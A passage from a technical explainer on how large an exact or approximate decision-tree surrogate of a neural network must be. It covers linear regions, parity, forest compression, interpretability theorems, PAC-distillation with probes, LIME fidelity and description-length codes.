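For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, this gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, close to the maximum of 4,657 for a single layer of 96 units. Montúfar and colleagues' formula gives at least 34.7 million regions for the best choice of weights.

The theorem does not guarantee that the number of regions stays low during training, so Hanin and Rolnick tested whether it does. They trained networks of this size to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help. The number of regions rose, but only to a small multiple of its starting value. They argue that having many regions requires units that switch on and off many times as the input changes. This takes either large weights or very precise coordination between units, and the usual training methods seem unlikely to produce either.

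These results are less reassuring for networks with many inputs. For networks that read 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions only along lines and planes through the space of possible images. When a network has fewer units than inputs, their upper bound for N units is 2^N, which is simply the number of conceivable on/off patterns of the units. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives the same bound. A network with 96 units could therefore have few regions in any one plane but as many as 2^96 overall.

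The count also depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in the literature that do not always give the same count. One of their examples is a network with two inputs and six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven regions if every on-off pattern of the hidden units counts, five if patterns that occur only along a line or at a point are excluded, and three if all inputs with the same formula count as one region. Another definition gives four regions because it requires them to be convex and to fit together edge to edge.

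Stargalla and colleagues also prove that counting regions is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer, so no known method can count them efficiently in every case. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard.

The number of regions affects surrogate size mainly when the output is a number. An exact tree with a linear formula in each leaf then needs at least one leaf for each different formula. This minimum does not apply to a classifier, which reports only whether a score passes a threshold. If the score is above the threshold for every input, a single leaf copies the classifier exactly, even if the score has millions of regions.

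### Parity

The unrolled trees test weighted sums, while the trees in the previous sections mostly tested one feature at a time. Single-feature trees can only approximate a sloping boundary with steps, so they cannot exactly copy even one unit that checks whether x₁ > x₂ when both vary continuously.

If every input is 0 or 1, an exact tree always exists, but it can be impractically large. The standard example is parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. Changing any single input changes the answer, so a tree can't stop until it has tested all of them. An exact tree for n inputs therefore needs 2^n leaves, or 1,048,576 for n = 20.

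A network can compute the same function with 20 hidden threshold units, which output 1 when their total reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. The first unit checks whether at least one input is 1, the second whether at least two are, and so on up to 20. The output unit adds the results with alternating signs:

h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − … − h₂₀

If s of the inputs are 1, the first s units output 1 and the rest output 0, so the total is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. The 20 hidden units and the output unit each have 20 weights and a threshold, which makes 21 × 21 = 441 parameters.

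Allowing some errors barely reduces the size of the tree. Suppose all inputs are equally likely. If a path tests fewer than 20 inputs, at least one remains unknown, so the answer at its leaf is right exactly half the time. Only a leaf that follows tests of all 20 inputs can do better, and it covers just one case in 1,048,576. A tree with k such leaves has a fidelity of at most

1/2 + k/2,097,152

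A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore agrees with the network on at most 50.05% of cases, and reaching 90% takes at least 838,861 leaves. For parity, fidelity rises nearly linearly with tree size along most of the frontier, and no small tree captures most of the function.

The size of the tree depends heavily on which tests it can use. TREPAN's m-of-n tests can check whether at least m of the 20 inputs are 1. A tree with these tests can find the exact number of 1s by repeatedly narrowing the range, which takes at most five tests per example and 21 leaves. TREPAN's greedy search might miss this tree, since no single input gives any information about parity. A tree that can test parity directly needs only one test and two leaves.

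Surrogate size therefore depends on which tests are allowed, as the ten-leaf tree for "at least two of the four" showed on a smaller scale. But allowing more tests doesn't solve the problem. If any yes-or-no function can be a test, the network itself can be one, and every two-way classifier has a copy with at most two leaves. A meaningful measure must either restrict the tests or count their complexity toward the surrogate's size. Craven and Shavlik do the latter by counting symbols, and under a similar rule a parity test on 20 inputs would add 20 to the size.

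### A small tree that is costly for a network

Converting in the opposite direction, from a decision tree to a network, often takes few units. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) gives a construction that turns any decision tree into an equivalent three-layer network. The first layer has one unit for each test in the tree, so a tree of height h needs at most 2^h − 1 units in that layer. A function that is simple for a tree may therefore also be simple for a network.

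*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) shows that the size needed for an exact match depends on how we measure the network and what it has to copy. In the paper's example, a decision tree outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In d dimensions, the tree needs only 2d tests, one for each side of the box. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which may be infinitely wide. Kumar measures the network's complexity by Radon total variation, which is roughly the smallest total size of the weights that can produce the function.

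With one input, this measure mostly adds up how much the slope of the function changes. If the output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance w, the slope increases by 1/w at the start of the rise and decreases by 1/w at the end, for a total of 2/w. The tree's output jumps, so w is 0 and the measure is infinite. Kumar proves that the measure is also infinite for boxes in any number of dimensions. With more than one dimension, replacing each test with a gradual ramp or an S-shaped curve does not generally make it finite. Blurring the whole box with a Gaussian does, but Kumar's upper bound on the measure then grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

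The cost is infinite only if the network's raw score has to equal the tree's output of 0 or 1. Kumar also constructs a smooth, finite-cost score that is at least 1 inside the box and below 1 everywhere outside it, so applying a threshold of 1 recovers the box exactly. For a shallow network, the infinite cost therefore comes from the sudden jump in the tree's output, and a copy that only has to give the right labels can avoid that jump.

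### Finding the smallest exact tree for a forest

It is sometimes possible to find the smallest exact copy of a forest of decision trees. The born-again trees of the previous section only approximated the model they copied. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest single tree, measured by depth or number of leaves, that gives the same answer as the forest on every possible input. They prove that finding this tree is NP-hard, as is checking whether a proposed tree matches the forest everywhere.

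Their algorithm relies on a forest's limited number of thresholds, which divide the inputs into a grid of cells. The forest's answer is constant within each cell, and the smallest tree never needs any other thresholds. To minimise depth, the algorithm considers box-shaped groups of cells. If the forest gives the same answer throughout a box, the minimum depth for that box is 0. Otherwise, the algorithm considers each way to split the box in two, finds the minimum depth for each part, and adds 1 to the larger. The smallest result across all splits is the minimum depth for the box. The algorithm stores these depths to avoid solving the same box twice.

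The number of boxes grows quickly. Five features with nine thresholds each give 100,000 cells and about 503 million boxes. Vidal and colleagues therefore prove several facts that reduce the work, such as that a box never needs a deeper tree than a larger box that contains it. Using these facts, the algorithm found provably smallest trees for a variety of real datasets. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* makes a similar point about NP-hard problems in general, reporting that leading solvers for one broad class of them have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

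The depth of the smallest exact tree is at most the sum of the depths of the forest's trees. Placing a copy of the second tree under every leaf of the first, a copy of the third under every leaf of the result, and so on, produces an exact tree of that depth. A forest of ten trees of depth 3 therefore has an exact copy with a depth of at most 30. Vidal and colleagues found that the smallest trees were generally shallower than this limit.

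Some forests nevertheless have no small exact tree. Suppose a forest has 21 trees, each of which tests a different yes-or-no input and votes for its value, and the forest outputs the majority value. The forest has 42 leaves. An equivalent single tree has to keep testing inputs until one value has 11 votes, and no order of testing makes it smaller because all the inputs play the same role, so it needs 705,432 leaves. *Comparison of Random Forests, BDD, and Neural Networks* proves a general result of this kind: for some forests of n trees with n nodes, an equivalent single tree needs at least on the order of 2^n/√n nodes.

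### Letting branches rejoin

Much of this size comes from repetition. After ten votes, the majority tree has a separate branch for every order in which those votes could have arrived, even though only the totals matter. A decision diagram also tests one input at a time, and differs from a tree only in letting different paths lead to the same node, which avoids this repetition. For 21 votes, it needs one test for each undecided pair of totals, with 0 to 10 votes on each side, or 11 × 11 = 121 tests instead of 705,431. For parity, the diagram only has to record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It needs one test for the first input and two for each of the other 19, or 39 in all, compared with 1,048,575 in the tree.

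Adnan Darwiche and co-authors have compiled neural networks whose inputs and units take only two values into decision diagrams. Compilation can start with a single unit. The diagram tests the unit's inputs in a fixed order and keeps a running total of their weights, and paths merge when they have the same total at the same stage. If the weights are small whole numbers, few totals are possible and the diagram stays small. The diagrams for individual units are then combined into one for the whole network. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a survey of explanation methods with formal guarantees, presents compilation as an alternative to running an automated reasoning program on the original model. Once the diagram exists, some questions that are hard to answer for the network become easy, such as how many inputs give the output 1.

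The combined diagram can still become very large. Its size depends on the order in which it tests the inputs, and some functions have no small diagram in any order. However, a small diagram guarantees a fairly small network. *Comparison of Random Forests, BDD, and Neural Networks* shows that a diagram of depth D with its n nodes spread evenly across the levels has an equivalent network of depth D + 1 whose number of units is proportional to n.

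An exact surrogate for a ReLU network with continuous inputs has to test weighted sums instead of single bits. In *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) convert these networks into exact equivalents called Typed Affine Decision Structures. They use symbolic execution, running the network on a symbol that stands for any input and following each case separately. Readers can inspect every step of the result, as with the unrolled trees, but they still have to make sense of the weighted sums.

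## When can a small surrogate match a network approximately?

A surrogate that is allowed a few errors can be much smaller than an exact one, but for functions such as parity it is barely smaller. Bressan and colleagues studied when allowing errors helps. They take any yes-or-no classifier c, which they call a concept, such as a network that labels inputs 0 or 1. They copy it with decision trees whose tests all come from a chosen class H, such as comparisons of single features with thresholds. They measure a tree's size by its depth and its error by the share of inputs on which it disagrees with c.

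They define three properties:

- c is approximable by H if, for every input distribution and every e above zero, some finite tree has an error of at most e.
- c is interpretable by H if a single function f(e) also limits the depth needed under every distribution, at least once e is small enough. How small may depend on the distribution.
- c is uniformly interpretable by H if a single function limits the depth for every distribution and every e, without that exception.

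"Interpretable" here describes only the depth of the tree, and a person might still be unable to follow it.

### The three-way theorem

We might expect many grades of difficulty, with the depth growing slowly for some concepts as e shrinks and quickly for others. Bressan and colleagues proved that there are only three possibilities when H has bounded VC dimension. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of points that the tests in H can divide in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points in the plane in all eight ways, unless the points are in a row, but no four points allow all sixteen. Lines in the plane therefore have a VC dimension of 3. For any c and any such H, exactly one of these holds:

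1. c is not approximable. Under some distribution, no tree gets the error below a certain level.
2. c is approximable but not interpretable. Trees can reach any accuracy under any distribution, but no function of e limits their depth for all distributions.
3. c is uniformly interpretable at constant depth. One number, which depends only on c and H, is deep enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

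If the VC dimension is unbounded, the proven limit in the last case grows with the logarithm of 1/e. It is an open question whether a constant limit also holds there.

The tree may have to change with e even if its depth doesn't. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, c is 1 only for the number 0, and each test checks whether the input is between 1 and some n. Half of the inputs are 0, a quarter are 1, an eighth are 2, and so on. A single test with n = 9 has an error of 1/1,024, and one with n = 19 has an error of about one in a million. A depth of one is enough for every e, but no single tree is, because n has to grow as e shrinks.

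### Cutting out a disk with straight lines

The paper illustrates the three cases with a ball, which in two dimensions is a disk. Tests that use only vertical lines can't distinguish points that lie directly above one another. If half of the inputs are at the disk's centre and half are at a point directly above it, outside the disk, every tree built from these tests is wrong half the time, so such trees can't approximate the disk.

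If the tests may use any straight line, a tree can approximate the disk by dividing the plane into cells around sample points and giving each cell the label of its point. The depth it needs depends on the input distribution, because the inputs may crowd around the edge of the disk, and a straight line stays close to a circle only for a short distance. Suppose the disk has radius 1, and the inputs lie on two circles, one just inside the edge and one just outside. If each circle is 0.01 from the edge, separating them completely takes about 16 lines. At a distance of 0.0001, it takes about 160. The distance can be as small as we like, so no fixed depth is enough for every distribution.

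The difficulty disappears if no inputs fall within a margin just outside the disk. A polygon drawn around the disk with its edges inside the margin then separates the two classes perfectly. If the margin is a tenth of the radius wide, an octagon fits. Three tests can find which eighth of the plane an input is in, and a fourth can compare it with that side of the octagon, so a tree of depth 4 is exact under every such distribution. The same method needs a depth of 6 for a margin of a hundredth and 8 for a thousandth. In higher dimensions, the limit on depth also depends on the number of dimensions.

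The unrolled trees of the previous section copy any ReLU classifier exactly, with at most one test per hidden unit and one for the output. Every ReLU classifier is therefore uniformly interpretable if the tests may use weighted sums of features. With single-feature tests, a network that checks whether x₁ > x₂ is approximable but not interpretable, because the inputs can be concentrated near the line x₁ = x₂.

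### Why the depth stops growing

The proof uses ideas from boosting, which combines many weak rules, each slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. The proof depends on whether some fixed depth d is enough to beat guessing by a fixed amount, such as being right 60% of the time, under every distribution.

Suppose that, however the inputs are drawn, some tree of depth d labels them correctly at least 60% of the time. Consider a game in which one player chooses an input, the other chooses a tree of depth d, and the second player wins if the tree labels the input correctly. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player can choose trees at random in a way that wins at least 60% of the time on each input. The majority vote of enough trees drawn this way is right on every input. Because H has bounded VC dimension, a fixed number of trees, r, is enough however many inputs there are.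 Stacking these trees under one another's leaves, as with the forests in the previous section, gives a single tree of depth at most r × d that computes the vote.

This works for any finite set of inputs. To extend it to a whole distribution, Bressan and colleagues take a sample large enough that every tree of depth r × d has nearly the same error on the sample as on the distribution. A smaller e requires a larger sample but not a deeper tree.

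Suppose instead that no depth is enough. Then for every depth, there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth do little better than guessing. Mixing such distributions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives one distribution on which the required depth exceeds any proposed limit f(e), so no intermediate grades exist.

### What the theorem leaves out

The constant can be enormous. A version of the boosting argument that works for any H gives a maximum depth of

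d / (2γ²) × ln(1/(2e))

where γ is the margin over guessing. If trees of depth 3 are always right at least 60% of the time, then γ is 0.1, and an error of 1% requires a depth of at most about 590. A tree that deep could have more leaves than there are atoms in the universe. A much shallower tree may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

A tree of modest depth can also have many leaves. Any function of 20 yes-or-no inputs has an exact tree of depth 20, so parity on 20 inputs is uniformly interpretable, though its exact tree has over a million leaves. Bressan and colleagues show that the three-way result also holds for other measures of size, including logical circuit size, but the constant can again be very large.

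A negative result can be misleading too, because interpretability requires a small tree to approximate the network under every distribution, and a user usually cares about only one. The check x₁ > x₂ is not interpretable with single-feature tests. But if the two features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a tree of depth 11 with 126 leaves disagrees with it on only 1/128 of inputs.

Finally, the theorem concerns only whether a tree exists. It gives no efficient way to find one, and Bressan and colleagues leave that problem aside.

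### Finding the tree by querying the network

The best general methods for finding a small tree are faster than trying every tree, but still slow. Suppose a network with d yes-or-no inputs computes exactly the same function as some tree of size s. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 method uses random labelled examples and takes about d^(log s) steps. Boix-Adserà notes that the tree it returns may be much larger than s.

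Queries to the network can speed this up. When all inputs are equally likely, *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) uses them to find a tree in about d² × s^(log log s) steps for a fixed error. If d is 1,000 and s is 1,024, this is about 10^16 steps, compared with 10^30 for the older method, ignoring hidden constants in both formulas. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still relies on the result.

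*Open Problem* (2022) asks for a method whose running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of d, s and 1/e. It also explains that random examples alone are unlikely to be enough, because a fast method that used only them would also solve the notoriously hard problem of finding the few inputs that affect a function among many that don't.

This almost polynomial time relies on the assumption that all inputs are equally likely. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* contrasts it with the hardness of the problem for arbitrary distributions. For problems of modest size, another option is software that searches for provably optimal trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that such software can copy a network if the network's outputs replace the true labels.

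### PAC-distillation

Querying a network reveals only its outputs, but its owner can also inspect its weights and internal activity. Boix-Adserà defines PAC-distillation to let an algorithm use this information. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard from learning theory. In PAC-learning, an algorithm receives random inputs with their labels and must find, with high probability, a model with a small error. In PAC-distillation, it also receives the network. This can't make the problem harder, because the algorithm can run the network to get the labels and ignore everything else.

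Sometimes queries alone let distillation take much less computation than learning from examples. Suppose a network has 1,000 input features but its output depends on only five of them. Learning this function from noisy random examples is thought to take about 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, steps. With access to the network, we can take two inputs that give different outputs, change half of the features on which they differ, and use the new output to tell which half contains a relevant feature. Repeating this on that half finds a relevant feature in about ten steps. The whole task takes a few hundred runs of the network, up to a constant factor.

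For decision trees, Boix-Adserà also uses the network's internal activations, the numbers that its units produce for a given input. The method assumes that the network exactly computes some small tree, and that its activations linearly represent each of the tree's partial conjunctions. A partial conjunction is the set of answers on a path from the top of the tree to any node, such as "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0". If φ(x) is the list of activations for input x, then each conjunction S must have a list of weights w for which

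w · φ(x) = 1 if x satisfies S, and 0 otherwise

for every x. The length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, must be at most some limit τ. Without a limit, the assumption would mean little, since given enough units, weighted sums can reproduce almost any function even from an untrained network.

If these assumptions hold and all inputs are equally likely, the algorithm finds an accurate tree of size s in time polynomial in d, s, 1/e, τ, the number of activations and their largest overall length. For other distributions, the time also grows with 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. This is manageable for a balanced tree, in which 2^r is close to s, but not for a long, thin tree of depth 50. This problem doesn't arise when all inputs are equally likely, because very few of them follow long paths. In a tree with 1,000 nodes, for example, cutting every path after 17 tests changes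 the output on less than 1% of inputs.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm first searches for conjunctions that the network represents. It starts with single conditions, of which there are 200 for 100 yes-or-no inputs. For each one, it fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that predicts whether the condition holds. It discards the conditions that the probe can't predict well, adds one condition to each of the others, and repeats. The search can reach any conjunction in the tree by extending shorter ones, because every shorter part of its path is also in the tree.

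The error allowed for a probe must shrink as the conjunctions get longer. A conjunction of five conditions, for example, holds for only 1 in 32 uniform inputs, so a probe that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 1/32. Boix-Adserà proves that limiting the weights limits how many conjunctions can pass, which keeps the search manageable.

To assemble the tree, the algorithm then estimates v(S) for each surviving conjunction S. This is the share of all inputs that satisfy S and get output 1 from the network, minus the share that satisfy S and get output 0. Each leaf adds its conjunction's v(S) to the tree's score if the leaf outputs 1 and subtracts it if the leaf outputs 0, so the score is twice the tree's fidelity, minus one.

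For the opening section's four-input network, v is 7/16 − 1/16 = 6/16 for "x₁ is 1" and −8/16 for "x₁ is 0". The two-leaf tree that outputs x₁ therefore scores 6/16 + 8/16 = 14/16, which corresponds to its fidelity of 15/16. Dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems first and reuses the answers, finds the highest-scoring tree that can be built from the surviving conjunctions.

This procedure can avoid the mistake that greedy methods made on the function that outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. The probes search the network's activations for x₁, so they can find it even though x₁ alone doesn't help predict the output.

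### Experiments with random trees

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on random trees with 100 yes-or-no inputs. He generated five trees at each of four depths, trained a five-layer network on examples from each tree, and tried to recover the tree from the network. Each step of the search kept only the k conjunctions with the lowest probe errors. The table shows the share of inputs on which the recovered tree was correct.

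| Depth of tree | k | Share correct, five trees | Average number of probes | Share of all possible probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 for all | 2,141 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.87–1.00 | 4,090 | 0.31% |
| 3 | 50 | 1.00 for all | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.74–0.88 | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 1.00 for all | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.69–0.81 | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.97–1.00 | 539,362 | 0.022% |

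Near-perfect recovery at depth 5 took over half a million probes, far fewer than the roughly 2.5 billion possible conjunctions, so the activations guided the search well. But that was a steep rise from about 2,000 probes at depth 2.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

These experiments were designed so that a small tree existed. A network trained on medical records or text may not match any small tree, even approximately. The theorem also does not cover a network that agrees with a small tree on only 95% of inputs. Boix-Adserà expects the linear-representation approach to extend to other kinds of simple model, and considers that more important than the result for trees.

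A network can also compute the same function as a small tree without representing the tree's parts. The four-input network is a single unit that a five-leaf tree matches exactly. The assumption fails for this network because we can't determine whether x₁ and x₂ are both 1 from any weighted sum of its inputs and output. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on which function it computes.

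There is broad evidence that networks represent some useful features linearly, but this theorem requires them to represent every partial conjunction of a particular tree that way. The recovery experiments support this assumption for networks trained on random trees. But they ranked conjunctions by probe error instead of applying the theorem's limit on the weights, so they provide less evidence about whether that limit is realistic. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it.

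In *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, Le and Weber (2026) tested the assumption in a harder setting. Their networks learned algorithms on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Each algorithm repeatedly updates every point with a small decision tree, but a single tree for the whole computation can be huge. For example, a single tree needs more than a million leaves to check exactly whether two points in a 22-point graph are at most two links apart. Le and Weber therefore distilled their networks into copies that apply a small tree repeatedly.

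They trained networks on graphs of six points, with six rounds of updates. The networks learned the tasks perfectly when the update trees had a depth of 2 or 3, but the distilled copies were only about 75% accurate at depth 2 and 90% at depth 3. At depth 2, accuracy stayed at 76% even when the search tried every possible conjunction, so the errors weren't caused by too narrow a search. The full algorithm needed too much computation even for six points, so the experiment used a simplified version, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

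The probes also performed poorly. Without a limit on the weights, their average squared error on test inputs was 0.21 at depth 2 and 0.33 at depth 3. For a feature that is always 0 or 1, the best constant guess has an error of at most 0.25. With a strict limit on the weights, the errors rose to 1.9 and 1.3. These higher errors probably reflect the fitting procedure more than the networks, because setting every weight to zero would satisfy the limit and give an error of at most 1. The results provide little support for the assumption in this setting, but they don't rule it out.

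### Does fidelity fall as networks get deeper?

One can also fix the surrogate's size and measure how well it matches different networks. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) did this in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* for local surrogates, which copy a network only near one input. LIME, a popular method of this kind, makes many slightly altered versions of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the input. Fidelity is the R² of this model against the network's outputs on such altered versions, averaged over many original inputs.

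Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared linear formulas, ordinary decision trees and neural decision trees. A neural decision tree is an ordinary tree in which each yes-or-no test has been replaced with a gradual transition and all the tests have then been adjusted together. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos proposed using neural decision trees in LIME, so they had an interest in the result.

They reported that fidelity fell as they added hidden layers to the networks. For linear formulas, R² often dropped below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers. For ordinary trees, it levelled off or fell after two or three, while neural decision trees kept a high score. They presented these results only as graphs, but they also gave exact scores for networks with four hidden layers:

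| Dataset | Linear formula | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris flowers | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

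The neural decision tree had the highest fidelity on seven of the eight datasets. The linear formula beat the ordinary tree on two datasets and both kinds of tree on the Ames data, and its scores were all at least 0.2. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that linear models are fundamentally unable to approximate deep networks, even locally.

Fidelity also depends on how the nearby inputs are chosen. GLIME, another version of LIME, keeps a linear formula but draws the altered inputs differently. In the same paper, it scored 0.83 on the breast cancer data and 0.91 on the Ames data, higher than the neural decision tree on both. On the breast cancer data, the change in sampling raised the linear formula's fidelity by 0.30.

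The comparison between the two kinds of tree also doesn't strictly hold size equal. A neural decision tree keeps the structure of the original tree, but its gradual tests let several leaves contribute to each prediction. Fidelity scores for trees mean little unless their size is controlled. *LIMEtree* (2020) fitted local trees to image classifiers, and its trees of unlimited depth matched the classifier perfectly because they could give every data point its own leaf.

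Eshbaugh measured the fidelity of linear surrogates across whole datasets instead of around single inputs. The surrogate for the insurance network, which had two hidden layers, scored 0.92. The surrogate for a California house-price network with one hidden layer scored about 0.65. It scored about the same on homes in the highest-income tenth, which he had left out of training, but only 0.29 on those in the lowest-income tenth. The two networks also differed in task and width, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adding layers. The results do show that a deeper network can be easier to copy than a shallower one, and that fidelity can vary greatly between groups of inputs to the same network.

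## How many bits does it take to describe a trained network?

The number of leaves in a tree can't be compared directly with the number of coefficients in a formula, but both models can be stored as files and their sizes compared in bits. The description length of a network is the number of bits needed to write it down in a specified code. The description doesn't have to be a surrogate or anything else a person could read, so it can be much shorter than any tree that copies the network.

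### A table, a tree and a list of exceptions

The minimum description length principle judges a model by how much it shortens the description of some data. In its simplest form, the two-part code, we first write down the model and then whatever the model gets wrong or leaves open:

total length = L(model) + L(data given model)

The best model has the smallest total. A more complicated model increases the first term, so it is better only if it reduces the second term by more.

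For example, a ten-input version of the network from the opening section outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 and at least one other input is 0. The data are its outputs for all 1,024 possible inputs. We can write down a tree using one bit per node to mark it as a test or a leaf, four bits per test to name the feature, and one bit per leaf for its output. We can write down the exceptions using ten bits for their count and ten bits to name each one.

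| Description | Bits for the model | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all the outputs | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Always 0, plus 511 exceptions | 2 | 5,120 | 5,122 |
| Two-leaf tree that outputs x₁, plus one exception | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Exact tree with 11 leaves | 72 | 10 | 82 |

The shortest description is the two-leaf tree with one exception, because describing the exact tree adds more bits than it saves by removing the exception. If the two-leaf tree had 20 exceptions, its total would be 219 bits, and with more than 100 exceptions, the table would be shorter.

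Naming each exception separately uses more bits than necessary when there are many. A better code uses the model's probabilities, so that an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If the model outputs x₁ with 90% confidence, each correct output takes 0.15 bits and each wrong one takes 3.3. With 102 exceptions, the outputs then take about 480 bits instead of over 1,000. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that this code length is the same as cross-entropy loss, which training a classifier usually minimises. Training therefore already shortens the second part of the code, and the main difficulty is describing the network itself.

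### The shortest possible program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages but not on the object. This is because a program in one language also works in another if we add an interpreter. The constant hardly matters for a very large object, but it can make up most of the length for a small one. Someone could even design a language in which one particular network has a one-bit program.

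No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. The length of any program that prints an object is an upper bound on the object's complexity. To show that no shorter program exists, we would have to know which shorter programs ever stop, and no general method can determine that. Chaitin showed that every formal system also has a constant, often no more than a few thousand bits, such that no specific string can be proved in it to have complexity above that constant. Yet nearly all long strings do, because there are so few short programs. For example, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible 1,024-bit tables have a program shorter than 1,014 bits.

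Every published code length for a network is therefore an upper bound, just like the size of an extracted tree.

### Writing down the weights

Blier and Ollivier explain description length with an example. Alice has a set of labelled images, Bob has the same images without labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Without any learning, each label takes log₂10, or 3.32, bits to send, which comes to 199,000 bits for the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST and 166,000 bits for the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR10. A network saves bits only if describing it and then encoding the labels using its predictions takes fewer bits in total.

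The obvious way to describe a network is to store each weight as a 32-bit number. A network with a million weights then takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the CIFAR10 labels take. Engineers who want to fit networks onto phones shorten this description by pruning and rounding the weights, retraining, and giving common values shorter codes.

Hinton and van Camp proposed a subtler method in 1993. Alice specifies a bell curve covering values that work about equally well, instead of an exact weight. She and Bob have already agreed on another bell curve, the prior, which describes weights in general. The number of bits needed is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two curves, a measure of how much the first differs from the second. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 1 takes about 3.3 bits when its standard deviation is 0.1, but only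 1.2 bits when it is 0.5, and a weight whose curve is the same as the prior takes none.

Alice still sends a specific value from the curve, but the bits used to choose it don't count toward the network's description length. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) justifies this with the "bits-back" argument. Alice can let some other message she wants to send determine which value she picks, and Bob can then recover that message from the value.

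### Coding the training instead

Prequential coding sends no weights. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks. Alice sends the first batch of labels, and both train their networks on it. She then encodes the next batch using the trained network's predictions, so that likely labels take fewer bits, and both train again. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels and can train the same final network as Alice.

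A simple learner shows how this saves bits. Suppose ten labels are all 1, and the learner sets the probability that the next label is 1 to the share of 1s among the labels it has seen, plus one imaginary 1 and one imaginary 0. It gives the first label a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and the tenth 10/11. The ten probabilities multiply to 1/11, so encoding the labels takes log₂11, or about 3.5, bits instead of ten.

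Blier and Ollivier compared the codes in 2018. For the three methods marked "over", they counted only the bits for the weights.

| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | Test accuracy | CIFAR10, thousands of bits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Pruned, rounded and coded weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
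| Weights restricted to a small random subspace | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Noisy weights | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

(The paper's text gives slightly worse results for noisy weights, including 24,100 bits for MNIST.)

Even the pruned and rounded networks took more bits to describe than the labels they were supposed to compress. Prequential coding gave by far the shortest codes, and its networks were accurate. The noisy-weight method did surprisingly badly, given that it directly minimises its own code length. It favoured small networks that predicted poorly.

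Blier and Ollivier also used noisy weights to train a network on random labels. A network trained in the ordinary way can memorise such labels and look successful on its training data. With noisy weights, the code length settled at the number of bits needed to send the labels without a network, and the weights held no information. With the true labels, the total code length was far lower, and about half of it described the weights.

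### Separating the network from its data

A prequential code describes the labels and the network together. To estimate how many of its bits describe the network, researchers subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the final network. The difference is called the regret. In the example of ten labels, the final learner gives each label a probability of 11/12, so encoding all ten takes about 1.3 bits, and the regret is 2.2 bits.

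*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) objects that this is only a heuristic, because nobody could rebuild the network from a message of that length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives it some theoretical support. It proves that the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights in a code that gives shorter codewords to weights that training produces more often. The proof requires the final network to fit its training labels well without the weights almost uniquely identifying those labels. Using the code would require knowing how often training produces each possible set of weights, so the theorem does not provide a message from which the network could be rebuilt.

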